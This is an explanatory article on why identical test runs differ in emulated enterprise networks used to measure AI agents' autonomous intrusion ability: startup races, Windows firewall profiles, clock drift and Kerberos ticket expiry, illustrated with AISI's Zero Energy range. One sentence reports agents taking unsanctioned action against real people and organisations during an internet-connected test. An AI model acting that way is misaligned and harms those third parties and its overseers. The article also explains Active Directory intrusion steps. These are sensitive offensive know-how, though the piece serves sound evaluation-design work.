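# Sources of nondeterminism in emulated enterprise networks used to test AI intrusion

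## What an emulated enterprise network is and why identical runs differ

An emulated enterprise network, usually called a cyber range or just a range, imitates a company's computer network so that someone can attack it in a test. It consists of virtual machines, isolated from the outside world, that run the same operating systems and services a company would run. Evaluators use ranges to test whether an AI agent (a language model connected to a program that executes its commands and returns the output) can break into an organisation without human help. A run is one attempt by one agent. It starts with a freshly prepared range and ends when the agent's time or token budget runs out. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of a run's cost.

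Two runs can differ even when the agent and the network are configured identically. A language model chooses its output partly at random, which is known as model sampling, so the same agent may start with a different machine each time. The emulated network, or range, also varies between runs. For example, a service may start late, or a scheduled job may run before the agent arrives in one run and after it in another. Differences that originate in the network are called range-side variance. They are easy to overlook because the range seems to be the fixed part of the experiment.

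### The Zero Energy results

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 finished runs. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. Lost runs can still distort a success rate if faults are more likely in some conditions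 than in others.

All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded, but they varied widely in time and cost. Constantin reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of model usage, while the median solve took 15.4 hours and $168. Half the runs therefore took at least about three times as long as the quickest. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

These figures don't show how much of the spread the range caused. A five-hour run could result from a lucky early guess by the model or from a network that happened to be in a favorable state. Separating the two causes requires experiments that hold either the model or the network constant while the other varies.

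The perfect score is also weaker evidence of uniformity than it looks, because an agent with a true success rate of 78% would still win twelve times out of twelve in about one batch in twenty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's average success was 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion tasks. At a success rate near 52%, a small change in the environment could easily change whether a run succeeds or fails.

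### What a range contains

A typical range has workstations like those employees use, servers for files, websites or databases, firewalls that control which machines can communicate, and one machine for the attacker. The Windows machines usually belong to a domain, a group of computers and accounts managed together through Microsoft's Active Directory. A server called the domain controller stores the accounts and checks logons.

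Zero Energy has three separate Active Directory forests, which are self-contained installations of one or more domains each. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists them as corporate, management, and research and development. The network's defences include a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks suspicious programs.

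Attackers care about domain controllers because an intruder who compromises Active Directory gains access to all the systems and users it manages, as The Stack notes. Domain controllers do most of their daily work over Kerberos, the ticket-based logon protocol of Windows domains. When an employee logs on, the workstation proves to the domain controller that it has the password and gets a ticket in return. To open a shared folder, the workstation exchanges that ticket at the domain controller for one valid on the file server, which accepts it without receiving the password. Tickets carry start and expiry times, so the protocol works only if the machines' clocks roughly agree.

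Much enterprise intrusion consists of obtaining someone else's tickets or passwords. The credentials an agent can find therefore depend on who has logged on recently and where, and whether those credentials work also depends on clocks and name lookups. All of these can change between runs.

Evaluators could avoid much of this with a simpler setup, and AISI started with one. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) says the institute initially relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a hidden string on a vulnerable server. A challenge is at most a handful of containers, lightweight packages that share their host's operating system core. Every container can see every other, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. The systems are nearly always Linux, there are few red herrings, and hardly any challenges model good defensive monitoring. Ghanem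 finds most existing ranges unsuitable too, because their builders designed them for human trainees or the reinforcement-learning programs of the early 2020s and gave the attacker too few wrong turns to take.

AISI chose to run a hypervisor, the program that hosts virtual machines, on physical servers and to nest the range's machines inside it. This lets the institute mix operating systems, arrange the network as it likes and run unpatched off-the-shelf software fairly safely. Real software adds realism, but it also adds nondeterminism because it brings its own timers, caches and background jobs, most of which nobody on the evaluation team wrote or chose.

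Other evaluators assemble their ranges differently. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested agents on commercial practice networks from Hack The Box, non-public exercises from a supplier of military ranges, and MHBench, an open-source platform that runs on OpenStack cloud software. Evaluators who use someone else's range presumably have less control over what starts when and are less able to find out afterwards.

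### What happens in one run

A run begins with fresh copies of the virtual machines. The evaluators boot them, wait until the services work, and start the agent on the attacker's machine. In Zero Energy, this was a virtual machine running Kali Linux, which comes with security-testing tools. According to Zorz, it had network access but no domain credentials. The goal was to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's built-in Administrator account.

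The run then proceeds in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding program executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which decides what to try next. Zorz puts the median token use for GPT-6.2 Astra at 73.1 million. The loop stops when the agent reaches the goal or exhausts its budget, and the evaluators then check whether it got what it reports. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, automates deployment, execution, recording and verification, and its stated aim is to provide realistic and reproducible conditions. With every source of variance, the difficulty is how far a range can be both realistic and reproducible.

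Designers may build an attack path into the network or leave the route open. AISI has described its ranges as hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged in sequential attack chains that begin at initial network access. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, has a chain of 32 steps. Zero Energy has no planted path, which probably widens the spread between runs, because two agents that take different routes will depend on different machines and chance differences in timing.

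Isolating the network is partly a safety measure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test with open internet access in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy test. Isolation also removes one large source of variation, the internet.

Runs are expensive enough that evaluators rarely have many. In The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token range test costs from $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro to about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Time is the tighter limit. Constantin gives the test period for GPT-6.2 Astra as 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours. Given the best and median times, the twelve runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, so some of them overlapped, presumably on separate copies of the range. Copies that share physical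 servers can slow one another down, which makes the range slightly different from run to run.

### Errors that every run shares

A fault in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the agent make its connections look internal, so it could reach protected services and domain controllers without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 adds that the models effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold, and that the next version of the range will test the outside and inside starting points separately.

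This is bias, an error that pushes every run in the same direction. Variance is the scatter of the runs around their own average. Repeating the test averages out the scatter but not the bias. A thousand more runs through the same faulty router would give a very precise estimate of how well the agent does with a head start, without revealing that the head start existed.

Emulation can itself cause bias, since even a perfectly repeatable range can differ from a real company in ways that matter. For example, AISI turned off a family of Windows protections that rely on virtualization, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked badly inside nested virtual machines. Every run therefore lacked those protections.

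### Splitting the variance

Let S be the outcome of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let E be the state of the range. E includes only what the range contributes by itself, such as the order in which services started, the hour at which a job runs, and the passwords a script generated. It excludes anything the agent causes, such as a server slowing down because the agent flooded it.

The variance of S then splits into two parts:

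Var(S) = E[Var(S|E)] + Var(E[S|E])

E before a square bracket means "the average of"; elsewhere it is the range's state. The first term is the variation among runs in the same state, averaged over all states, and comes mainly from model sampling. The second term measures how much the success rate varies between states, which is the range's contribution to the total variation.

Suppose a range has two equally likely states. In the first, a maintenance account has already logged on to a certain server when the agent gets there, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.9. In the second, the account logs on too late, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.3. The overall success rate is 0.6. The variance of an outcome that is either 1 or 0 is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within the first state and 0.3 × 0.7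 = 0.21 within the second, which average to 0.15. The remaining 0.09, or three eighths of the total, comes from the difference between the range's two states, because each success rate is 0.3 from the mean and 0.3 squared is 0.09.

If the evaluators try to reduce the scatter by fixing the range in one state for every run, the variance of 0.09 between states disappears from their data. They will then report a success rate of about 0.9 or about 0.3, depending on which state they chose, instead of the 0.6 that the agent achieves across both. If they chose the easy state, the standard error over twelve runs falls from about 0.14 to about 0.09, so the result looks more trustworthy even though it is now biased upward by 0.3.

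The same formula holds with hours or dollars in place of S. The analysis of Zero Energy needs one of these measures because GPT-6.2 Astra's success had no observed variance to split.

### Four ways to treat a source

Evaluators who have found a source of range-side variance can do one of four things with it.

- They can remove it, as when they uninstall a program that checks for updates at odd moments.
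- They can pin it, which means holding it at one fixed value in every run. The update check stays, and always happens ten minutes in.
- They can draw it from a seed, a recorded number from which a pseudo-random generator reproduces the same sequence of choices. The time of the check differs between runs, but anyone with the seed can recreate it.
- They can leave it free and accept whatever happens.

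Seeding also makes comparisons between agents more precise. Suppose evaluators compare two agents that both have the success rates in the example above. If each agent gets its own random state in each run, the difference between their results in a pair of runs has variance 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. If both get the same seeded state in each pair, the variance due to the range's state cancels and the total drops to 0.30, with both states still in the sample. Pinning the range to the easy state would reduce the variance further, to 0.18, but would leave the hard state untested.

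Some sources of nondeterminism cannot be seeded. The load on a physical server at a given instant does not come from a random number generator, so the practical choice is often between reducing its effect and recording it.

The right treatment for each source of variation depends on whether a known intrusion technique needs the variation itself, only the feature that varies, or neither. Some attacks work only when two events happen in a particular order, and that order changes between attempts. If the range fixes the order, the attack either always fails or always works. Using a stolen Kerberos ticket requires clocks that agree, not clocks that drift, so evaluators can synchronize the clocks without ruling out the attack. If no known technique needs the variation or the feature, they can remove the source altogether.

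The test is limited to known techniques so that its result doesn't depend on which attacks someone can imagine. For Windows domains, an official starting point is the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five allied agencies on 17 common techniques they have observed against Active Directory. But such a list covers only techniques that have already been seen. Thesis9 reports that in Zero Energy both Astra models carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", building tools and testing their own hypotheses. An agent like that may find a use for an irregularity that no listed technique relies on. Applying the test will then tend to remove too much, which is a reason to prefer seeding an irregularity to removing it when both take about the same effort.

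## Service startup order and readiness

When evaluators boot a range, the hypervisor starts the virtual machines, often several at once. Each machine loads its operating system at a speed that depends on how much disk and processor time it gets. The operating system then starts dozens of services in parallel, many of which depend on services on other machines. For example, a web application needs its database, and a Windows machine in a domain needs the domain controller and a DNS server, which translates names into network addresses.

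If the other machine doesn't answer yet, the service may retry, stop, or continue with a fallback setting. Retrying usually only causes a delay, and a stopped service is easy to notice. Fallback settings are worse for a test because the machine appears to work but can stay in a different state for the rest of the run.

A service is ready when it answers requests correctly, which may be seconds or minutes after its process starts. Tools that control startup order mostly monitor the process itself, unless configured to check more.

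### Startup order in systemd, Docker Compose and Windows

Most Linux distributions start services with systemd, which has separate settings for what a service needs and when it starts. According to the systemd manual, `Requires=` and the weaker `Wants=` make one service start another but do not affect the order. `After=` sets the order by delaying a service until the other has finished starting. If a web application requires a database but has no `After=` line, the two start at the same time, and which is ready first depends on the load.

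`After=` is only as reliable as the test for when a service has finished starting. Under the usual default, `Type=simple`, systemd considers a service started as soon as it has created the new process, before the process has loaded the service's program. According to the systemd manual, starting such a service succeeds even if the program file is missing. Under `Type=notify`, systemd waits for the service to send a message that it is ready, but this works only if the service's developers wrote support for it.

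systemd also controls only its own machine. A database on another server can still be rebooting, as the course page *Reliability and resources* notes, and no `After=` line will wait for it.

Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of containers from one configuration file, uses the `depends_on` setting to start one container before another, such as a database before a web service. By default, Compose waits only until the database container is running, according to Docker's *Control startup and shutdown order in Compose*, and the database may not yet accept connections. With the condition `service_healthy`, Compose creates the web container only after the database passes a health check, a test command that the range's author supplies. In Docker's example, the command checks every ten seconds whether a PostgreSQL database is ready, with up to five retries.

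Windows services can declare dependencies on other services on the same machine. An administrator can also give a service a delayed automatic start, which holds it back until the ordinary automatic services have started and a further delay has passed. That delay is usually quoted as two minutes, but a registry setting can change it, so evaluators should measure it on their own machines. The delay doesn't depend on whether anything on the network responds. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article recommends a delayed start for one service on domain controllers, together with an explicit dependency on the DNS service.

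### A server with the wrong firewall profile

The service in Dell's article is Network Location Awareness, which on many Windows versions determines the type of network a machine is on. Windows Firewall has three sets of rules, the public, private and domain profiles, and applies the one that matches the network type. New networks are public by default. A machine switches to the domain profile only after authenticating to a domain controller, and an administrator can't select that profile manually.

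Microsoft's *Domain-joined machines can't detect the domain profile* describes how a machine detects that profile. The machine first asks DNS for the name of a domain controller. It then connects to that controller on TCP port 389, which serves LDAP, the protocol for directory queries, and authenticates over the connection. If every step succeeds, the firewall applies the domain profile.

Suppose a member server (a domain machine that isn't a domain controller) boots in 20 seconds, while the domain controller, which is also the range's DNS server, needs 90. The member server's DNS query fails, so it applies the public profile. Only the domain profile has the rule that allows file sharing, so an attacker who scans the server finds the file-sharing port closed. If the attack path runs through a shared folder on that server, the attacker can't use it in this run. In the next run, the domain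 controller is ready first and the port is open. The cause won't be clear from the transcripts, because the first shows only that the agent scanned a server, found little and moved on.

The wrong profile can also expose ports. A bug in Windows Server 2025 made restarted domain controllers use the standard firewall profile, and heise online's *Windows update problems* reports that they could become unreachable or answer on ports that the domain profile should block. Microsoft has since fixed the bug, according to Techzine's *Microsoft fixes connection issues in Windows Server 2025*, but ranges often contain deliberately unpatched machines that can still have it. Windows OS Hub's *Wrong Network Profile on Windows Server after Reboot* (2025) describes the same general problem on domain controllers and member servers running Windows Server 2019 and 2022.

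Windows repeats the check when the network changes. Microsoft's list of triggers includes a new or removed address or route, a reconnected or re-enabled adapter, and DHCP events such as lease renewals. The list doesn't include the domain controller coming online.

Several of these triggers fire almost together while a machine sets up its network, but the extra checks may not help. By default, Windows caches a failed search for a domain controller for 45 seconds, and the DNS client separately caches a failed lookup for 5 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Windows Firewall profile doesn't always switch to Domain*. That article concerns VPN connections, but the lookup is the same. An answer in Microsoft's *Network location awareness not detecting domain network from offsite location* confirms that later checks reuse the cached failure. In the example, the member server could therefore finish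 all its startup checks before the domain controller is ready. The next lease renewal will trigger another check if the server gets its address by DHCP, but if the address is fixed, there may be no further check for the rest of the run.

How long the error lasts also depends on the Windows version. For Windows 7 and versions from the same period, Microsoft's *A computer can't identify the network* describes a location service that keeps retrying for a couple of minutes even at its lowest retry setting. On such a machine, a domain controller that is one minute late may cause no problems. Since Windows 11, a different component has detected the network, and Windows Server 2025 disables the old service by default, so evaluators can't assume that a result from one version holds for another.

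A firewall can keep the wrong profile after the startup failure that caused it has cleared. *Windows Firewall Public profile when using IPsec*, by Jimmy, a Microsoft employee, describes a support case in which virtual servers occasionally had the public profile after a reboot. The DNS lookup had failed during startup, and the firewall kept the public profile even though the same lookup worked soon afterwards. The domain controller was already running, but it still held encryption state from before the servers rebooted. That state could block traffic for up to five minutes, and the virtual machines restarted faster than that.

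Group Policy, the system that distributes settings and scripts to the machines in a domain, has a similar race. If a machine can't find a domain controller at startup, its startup scripts don't run, although a later background refresh of the policy succeeds, according to Microsoft's *Netlogon event ID 5719 or Group Policy event 1129 is logged*. If a startup script installs the range's monitoring program, some runs may lack it. Windows also seems to base its wait for the network on earlier boots. In the article's log, it waited 776 milliseconds, exactly twice the recorded average of 388, with an upper limit of 30 seconds. A machine cloned from an image that always booted on an idle host might therefore wait too briefly at first on a busy one.

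In an invented example, the member server has the wrong profile in 10% of runs, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with the port open and 20% with it closed. The overall success rate is then 56%. By the formula in the previous section, the range contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.0144 to a total variance of about 0.246, or 6%. This share is small, but a batch of twelve runs has a 72% chance of including at least one with the wrong profile. The effect could be larger in a real range, because a late domain controller can put every member server on the wrong profile at once.

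### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a fixed sleep, in which the evaluators start the machines, wait a set time such as ten minutes, and then start the agent. *Reliability and resources* objects that a sleep relies on a guess about startup time instead of specifying the dependency, so a 15-second sleep fails if the database takes 16 seconds. A wait that is long enough for one copy of a range may be too short when a dozen copies boot on the same physical servers. A fixed sleep also can't solve the problem in the firewall example, since the server may keep the wrong profile however long the evaluators wait.

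Dependency declarations work well within one machine. For example, on a domain controller that uses itself for DNS, Dell's remedy makes the location service start after the DNS service it needs. A member server has no local DNS service to wait for, but evaluators can get the same effect by starting the domain controller first and the member servers only after it responds.

Confirming that a service is ready requires a health check that tests more than whether a port is open. An open port on the domain controller shows only that some program accepts connections. A better check has each member server find the domain controller and authenticate to it. To catch a wrong firewall profile, the check should read the profile on the member server itself with a standard Windows query. If the profile is wrong, the evaluators can restart the network adapter so that Windows detects the network again, or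 discard the boot. They can also scan from the attacker's machine and compare the open ports with a list, which catches other faults that change which ports are open.

Evaluators can also boot the range once, check it, save every machine with its memory, and start all runs from that snapshot. This avoids startup races because the services are already running when each run begins. But if one server had the wrong profile when the snapshot was taken, every run inherits the error, which then biases all the results instead of adding variance between runs. The evaluators need to save all the machines at nearly the same moment so that connections between them survive, and they have to correct the clocks after resuming. Even then, Windows may repeat its domain check if the hypervisor reconnects the virtual network adapters, possibly before the domain controller has resumed.

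The most thorough check is to carry out a complete known attack before each run, since this tests everything the attack needs, including conditions nobody thought to list. But the attack also leaves files, log entries and logged-on accounts behind, and may set off defences, so the evaluators have to reset the range afterwards. If they reset it by rebooting, the agent gets a boot that nobody has tested. They can avoid this by taking a memory snapshot before the known attack and returning to it before the agent starts.

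### Testing a range by attacking it

The AI Security Institute has built a check of this kind into its evaluation software. *Inspect Cyber* presents an open-source Python package that the institute had already used for tasks from capture-the-flag challenges to ranges with Active Directory. Developers can use the package to define variants of an evaluation, including one that contains a solution script.

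`verify_solutions()` runs that script without calling a model and passes the result through the normal scoring process. Any score below perfect suggests a mistake in the set-up, according to AI Security Institute's *Configuration Validation*. The guide recommends that scripts avoid inside knowledge of the evaluation because, for example, a script that skips the search for a password won't reveal that the password is missing. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* page recommends the same check for a public set of capture-the-flag challenges.

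In the guide's example, a change in Kali Linux made many evaluations impossible to solve. Developers who ran their solutions automatically after each code change would have noticed early. Others might have found out only when they ran the full evaluation, or might have blamed the agent for the failures.

The Kali fault was persistent, so a single check can find it. Intermittent startup faults are harder to detect. If a range boots badly one time in ten, a single check misses the fault nine times in ten, and it takes 29 independent boots to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeated scripted attacks can also measure how much a range varies, though this takes more work than verifying that the range can be solved. A solution script covers only the path its author knows, which is a serious limit for a range like Zero Energy that has no planted path.

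*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs ranges automatically from whole attacks. It takes vulnerable applications that other people have packaged in containers and combines them into networks where an attacker must compromise three machines in sequence. Attacks that work separately often fail when combined. Sometimes one step doesn't provide what the next requires, as when a flaw lets the attacker read files but the next step needs the ability to run commands. The researchers call this a capability dependency. There are also runtime dependencies, which determine whether an attack still works from its new position. For example, the newly compromised machine may lack a necessary tool, or the network may block a return connection.

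RangeFactory has three stages:

1. Language-model agents attack each application separately and test what the compromise allows. The system stores the results with a working attack procedure. This succeeded for 239 of 257 applications.
2. The system fits the applications into templates of company networks and rejects combinations with known conflicts. Of 23,789 proposals, 1,840 remained.
3. The system deploys each candidate, checks that its services are ready and its machines can communicate, and has an agent attempt the whole attack with the stored procedures. A further agent diagnoses failures and decides whether to retry the attack or reject the combination. Of the 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed, or 62.4%.

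The researchers examined 200 candidates from the second stage in more detail. The environment checks passed in 190, but the agent completed the attack on its first attempt in only 89. Retries raised the number to 120. An evaluator who relied on the checks alone would have accepted 70 ranges in which nobody had shown that the attack worked. The checks may have been shallow, because Jiang and colleagues' sample configuration defines readiness as a response on one TCP port.

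A failed attack doesn't prove that the range is broken, since the agent may have made a mistake. Another model completed 12 of the 150 rejected candidates it was given.

Startup timing probably explains few of the failures. The researchers built every chain of three vulnerabilities at four network sizes, and the 1,148 successes come from 287 chains that each passed at all four. If timing had decided many outcomes, some chains should have passed at one size and failed at another, unless the researchers kept only chains that passed at all four. Most failures therefore look like fixed conflicts or attacks that the agent consistently couldn't manage.

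RangeFactory validates a range when it builds it, but not before every run. Deployment or runtime failures interrupted 73 of the 5,740 attack attempts collected on accepted ranges (about 1.3%), which gives a rough rate for obvious faults. That count wouldn't include a server that silently applied the wrong firewall rules. RangeFactory also uses only Linux containers, so its results can't show how often Windows domains fail to start properly.

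Deployment and the first validation attempt took 16.2 minutes on average. Repeating this before each run would add about a quarter to the one-hour limit the researchers gave their agents, but less than 2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. However, a known solution to that range might take much longer to execute.

### The first boot and later restarts

A readiness gate lets the agent start only after a set of checks has passed. *AgentCyberRange* monitors whether its targets are ready and records enough about how a run ended to distinguish agent failures from infrastructure failures. A good gate can remove most of the variance from the first boot, but only for the conditions it checks.

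Delaying the test until the range passes the readiness gate reduces realism only slightly. A freshly deployed range starts all its machines at once. Companies rarely do this, and Windows OS Hub advises administrators not to reboot all their domain controllers together. Real intruders usually arrive in a network that has been running for days or weeks, so a range that has passed the gate resembles their situation more closely than one still booting.

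The gate itself introduces a small variation. If it opens after 4 minutes in one run and 11 in another, the agent starts at a different point relative to any job that runs a set time after boot. Evaluators can instead start the agent at a fixed time after boot, late enough that the network is nearly always ready, and discard boots where it isn't. They should record how many they discard, because a rising number may mean the physical servers are overloaded.

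Restarts during the run need different treatment, because known attack techniques depend on them. Intruders often arrange for their access to survive a reboot (persistence), and a change to a service's settings may take effect only when the service restarts. *AgentCyberRange* periodically restarts some machines during the task to test whether the agent has kept a way back in. Restoring those machines from a snapshot taken before the attack would erase the agent's work and invalidate the test.

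Evaluators should therefore make the first boot repeatable and let later ones run normally. They can use a seed to generate the times of planned restarts and leave service startup order to the operating system. A machine that restarts alone usually finds the domain controller already running, so it is less likely to get the wrong firewall profile than during the first boot. If it still gets the wrong one, the agent should have to deal with the closed port, as a real intruder would.

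Containers can make later restarts less realistic. In Docker's example, Compose restarts the web application along with its database only when someone restarts the database through Compose. If an attacker crashes the database, the web application may keep a dead connection that a company's own restart rules would have repaired. Range builders can reproduce those rules and test them by crashing the database. For both containers and virtual machines, they should log the state of services and firewalls after each restart so a reviewer can tell whether the agent missed an open port or the port was closed.

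## Clock drift and time jumps

When evaluators start a run from a memory snapshot, every machine's clock resumes from the time of the snapshot. If the snapshot is three days old, the clocks are three days behind until something corrects them, and the corrections may not reach every machine at once. This matters because Kerberos tickets, one-time codes and certificates are valid only for limited periods.

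Drift is the rate at which a clock gains or loses time, usually given in parts per million (ppm). A clock with a drift of 50 ppm gains or loses 50 microseconds every second. Skew is the difference between two clocks at one moment. Logons depend on skew, so drift affects them only if it has time to build up.

### How a virtual machine keeps time

At startup, an operating system reads the date and time from a battery-backed hardware clock or from a server on the network. It then keeps track of time on its own. A guide by the hypervisor maker VMware (2008) describes two methods. In tick counting, a timer interrupts the operating system at a fixed rate, such as 100 times a second, and the system counts the interrupts. In tickless timekeeping, the system reads a hardware counter whenever it needs the time.

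A virtual machine that keeps time by counting timer ticks can fall behind, because the hypervisor has to emulate the timer and the machine may be waiting for the processor when a tick is due. VMware's hypervisor tracks the backlog of undelivered ticks and delivers ticks faster until the clock catches up. If the backlog passes 60 seconds, the hypervisor resets its record of the backlog to zero, and the clock stays behind until other software corrects it.

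If a machine expects 64 ticks a second, a common rate in older versions of Windows, and an overloaded server delivers only 60, its clock loses one second in every 16. The lag reaches the 60-second limit after 16 minutes and, if uncorrected, grows to five minutes after 80 minutes.

A machine that reads a counter doesn't have this problem, because the counter keeps running while the machine waits. *Timekeeping Virtualization for X86-Based Architectures* (Amsden, 2010) explains how this works with the processor's cycle counter. The virtualization hardware can add a fixed offset to the counter, so that each virtual machine reads its own value. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, also offers a host-supplied clock, which gives the virtual machine a multiplier and an offset for converting the counter into nanoseconds. These keep the time correct even if the machine moves to a server whose processor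 runs at a different speed.

Some old systems in ranges keep time very badly. Certain Linux kernels from before about 2007 add too many ticks when compensating for lost ones, and VMware observed clocks that gained 10% or more as a result. At 10%, a clock would be five minutes fast after 50 minutes. Broadcom's *Troubleshooting timekeeping issues in Linux guest operating systems* still lists late ticks among the things to check.

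Neither method covers a virtual machine that stops altogether, which happens when someone suspends it or restores a snapshot, and more briefly when the hypervisor moves it to another server. VMware Tools, a set of programs installed inside the virtual machine, normally sets the clock to the host's time afterwards. A machine without such tools resumes with the old time.

### NTP and the Windows time hierarchy

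Most systems correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A machine requests the time from a time server, allows for the network delay, and then either sets its clock directly or runs it slightly faster or slower until the error is gone.

Windows domains synchronize time through a hierarchy. Member machines get the time from domain controllers, which get it from the domain controller that holds the PDC emulator role. Microsoft recommends that the PDC emulator in the forest's root domain use a time source outside the domain. An isolated range has no such source unless the evaluators provide one. Without it, the domain's clocks still agree with each other, but they may disagree with those of machines outside the hierarchy, such as the attacker's Kali Linux machine. Zero Energy's three forests each have their own hierarchy, and their clocks agree only if the forests share a time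 source.

The corrections can be slow. With the default settings in Microsoft's documentation, a domain member waits at least 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes) between time requests, and the interval can grow to 32,768 seconds (about nine hours). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, which would fit between two requests at the longest interval. Windows also treats a sudden offset of five seconds or more as a possible glitch and ignores it unless it persists.

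The size of the error also affects how a domain member corrects its clock. It sets the clock at once if the error exceeds five minutes, and usually corrects smaller errors gradually. In Microsoft's worked examples for Windows Server 2012 R2 and earlier, a machine that is four minutes off jumps to the right time, while one that is three minutes off adjusts slowly, so the smaller error can last longer.

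By default, domain controllers also don't correct clock errors of more than 48 hours and only log an event, whereas member machines accept a correction of any size. Microsoft's *How to configure the Windows Time service against a large time offset* confirms that Windows ignores time samples outside the limit. If a range relies on NTP alone, a domain controller restored from a one-day-old snapshot will return to the correct date, but it will stay in the past if the same snapshot is restored at three days old. The member machines will follow their domain controller, so a Kali machine with the correct date will be days ahead of the domain.

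### How much error changes an outcome

At 50 ppm, a clock drifts by 0.00005 × 86,400 = 4.32 seconds a day. The usual Kerberos tolerance is 300 seconds, so a clock that starts out correct takes 300 / 4.32 ≈ 69 days to drift that far. VMware says hardware timers typically drift by up to 100 ppm. Even two clocks drifting at that rate in opposite directions would take more than 17 days to differ by 300 seconds. Virtual machines on the same physical server inherit the same hardware drift, so the skew between them grows more slowly.

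A Zero Energy run could have lasted at most 96 hours, and a clock that drifts by 50 ppm is off by 17 seconds after that time. Ordinary drift will therefore almost never break a logon during a run. A six-minute pause, however, causes as much clock error as 83 days of drift at that rate.

Virtual clocks are precise enough for a five-minute tolerance if nothing pauses the machine or starves it of CPU time, though vendors differ on how precise they are. Microsoft reports that its Hyper-V hypervisor can keep Windows Server 2016 virtual machines within 10 microseconds of the host. Meinberg's *Time Synchronization In Virtual Machines* advises against using a virtual machine as a time server for physical ones, because its time is usually less accurate and has more jitter.

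Kerberos limits how far apart two machines' clocks can be because of replay attacks, in which an intruder records someone's logon message and sends it again. Each message contains the time it was sent, so the server can reject old messages by their time alone and only has to remember those from the last few minutes to catch repeats. The Kerberos standard, *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), recommends a tolerance of five minutes, which is also the Windows default according to Microsoft's *Maximum tolerance for computer clock synchronization*. MIT's *Clock Skew* adds that the check also prevents intruders from setting a clock back to keep using expired tickets.

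Too much clock skew doesn't always stop a logon. A default setting in *krb5.conf* makes the MIT Kerberos library use the times in tickets to calculate the difference between the local clock and the domain controller's. The library then corrects its later messages without changing the system clock. Attack tools with their own Kerberos code may not make this correction, so one program may work while another fails on the same Kali machine.

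The Kerberos standard has separate error codes for excessive skew, an expired ticket and a ticket that isn't valid yet, and the error message includes the server's time. A capable agent can work out the problem from this, in which case the skew uses up some time and tokens but doesn't make the run fail. Evaluators can also search transcripts for these codes to count the runs that had clock problems.

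One-time codes tolerate much less clock error. In the *TOTP* standard (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011), the device and the server each compute the code from a shared secret and the number of 30-second steps since 1970. The standard recommends that the server accept codes from at most one earlier step to allow for network delay. If the server does this and the device is 45 seconds slow, a code submitted in the first half of the server's current step is two steps old and fails, while a code submitted in the second half is one step old and works. Half of all logons therefore fail, depending only on the second at which they happen. If the device is 10 seconds fast and the server accepts no later steps, a third of its codes are rejected.

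Servers can allow for more drift than this. M'Raihi and colleagues calculate that a server which accepts two earlier steps tolerates up to about 89 seconds of drift. A busy physical server could still cause that much skew within one run.

Certificates contain a start date and an end date, and programs that check them normally make no allowance for clock skew. Because most certificates last for months or years, small errors matter only near those dates. For example, if a range issues certificates during deployment and the issuing server's clock is two minutes fast, other machines may reject the certificates for the first two minutes. Certificates made when the range was built can also expire between one batch of runs and the next, which would make the later batch harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the agents.

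### Tickets that expire during a run

According to Microsoft's *Kerberos Policy*, the ticket-granting ticket a Windows user gets at logon and the service ticket for a single service both last 10 hours by default, and the holder can renew a ticket-granting ticket for up to seven days. Other systems may allow longer lifetimes, since Neuman recommends a maximum of one day.

If Zero Energy used the Windows defaults, a ticket obtained at the start of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run would still have been valid at the end. In a median-length run (15.4 hours), it would have expired about two thirds of the way through. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours is longer than four ticket lifetimes. An agent that has the account's password can get a new ticket, but one that has only a stolen ticket must renew it before it expires or find another.

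Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for service ticket* explains that an expired service ticket prevents new connections but doesn't interrupt existing ones. An agent might therefore keep working in an open session for hours and discover the expired ticket only when the connection drops.

The ticket lifetime is the same in every run, so it doesn't add range-side variance by itself. But it amplifies differences in speed, because tickets can expire during a slow run that would still be valid during a fast one. Some of those differences come from neither the range nor the agent's decisions. If the model provider's servers are busy, the same number of tokens takes more hours, and more tickets expire. Evaluators who limit runs by tokens should therefore also record the hours. A test with a one-hour limit, like RangeFactory's, normally ends before any tickets expire at the default settings.

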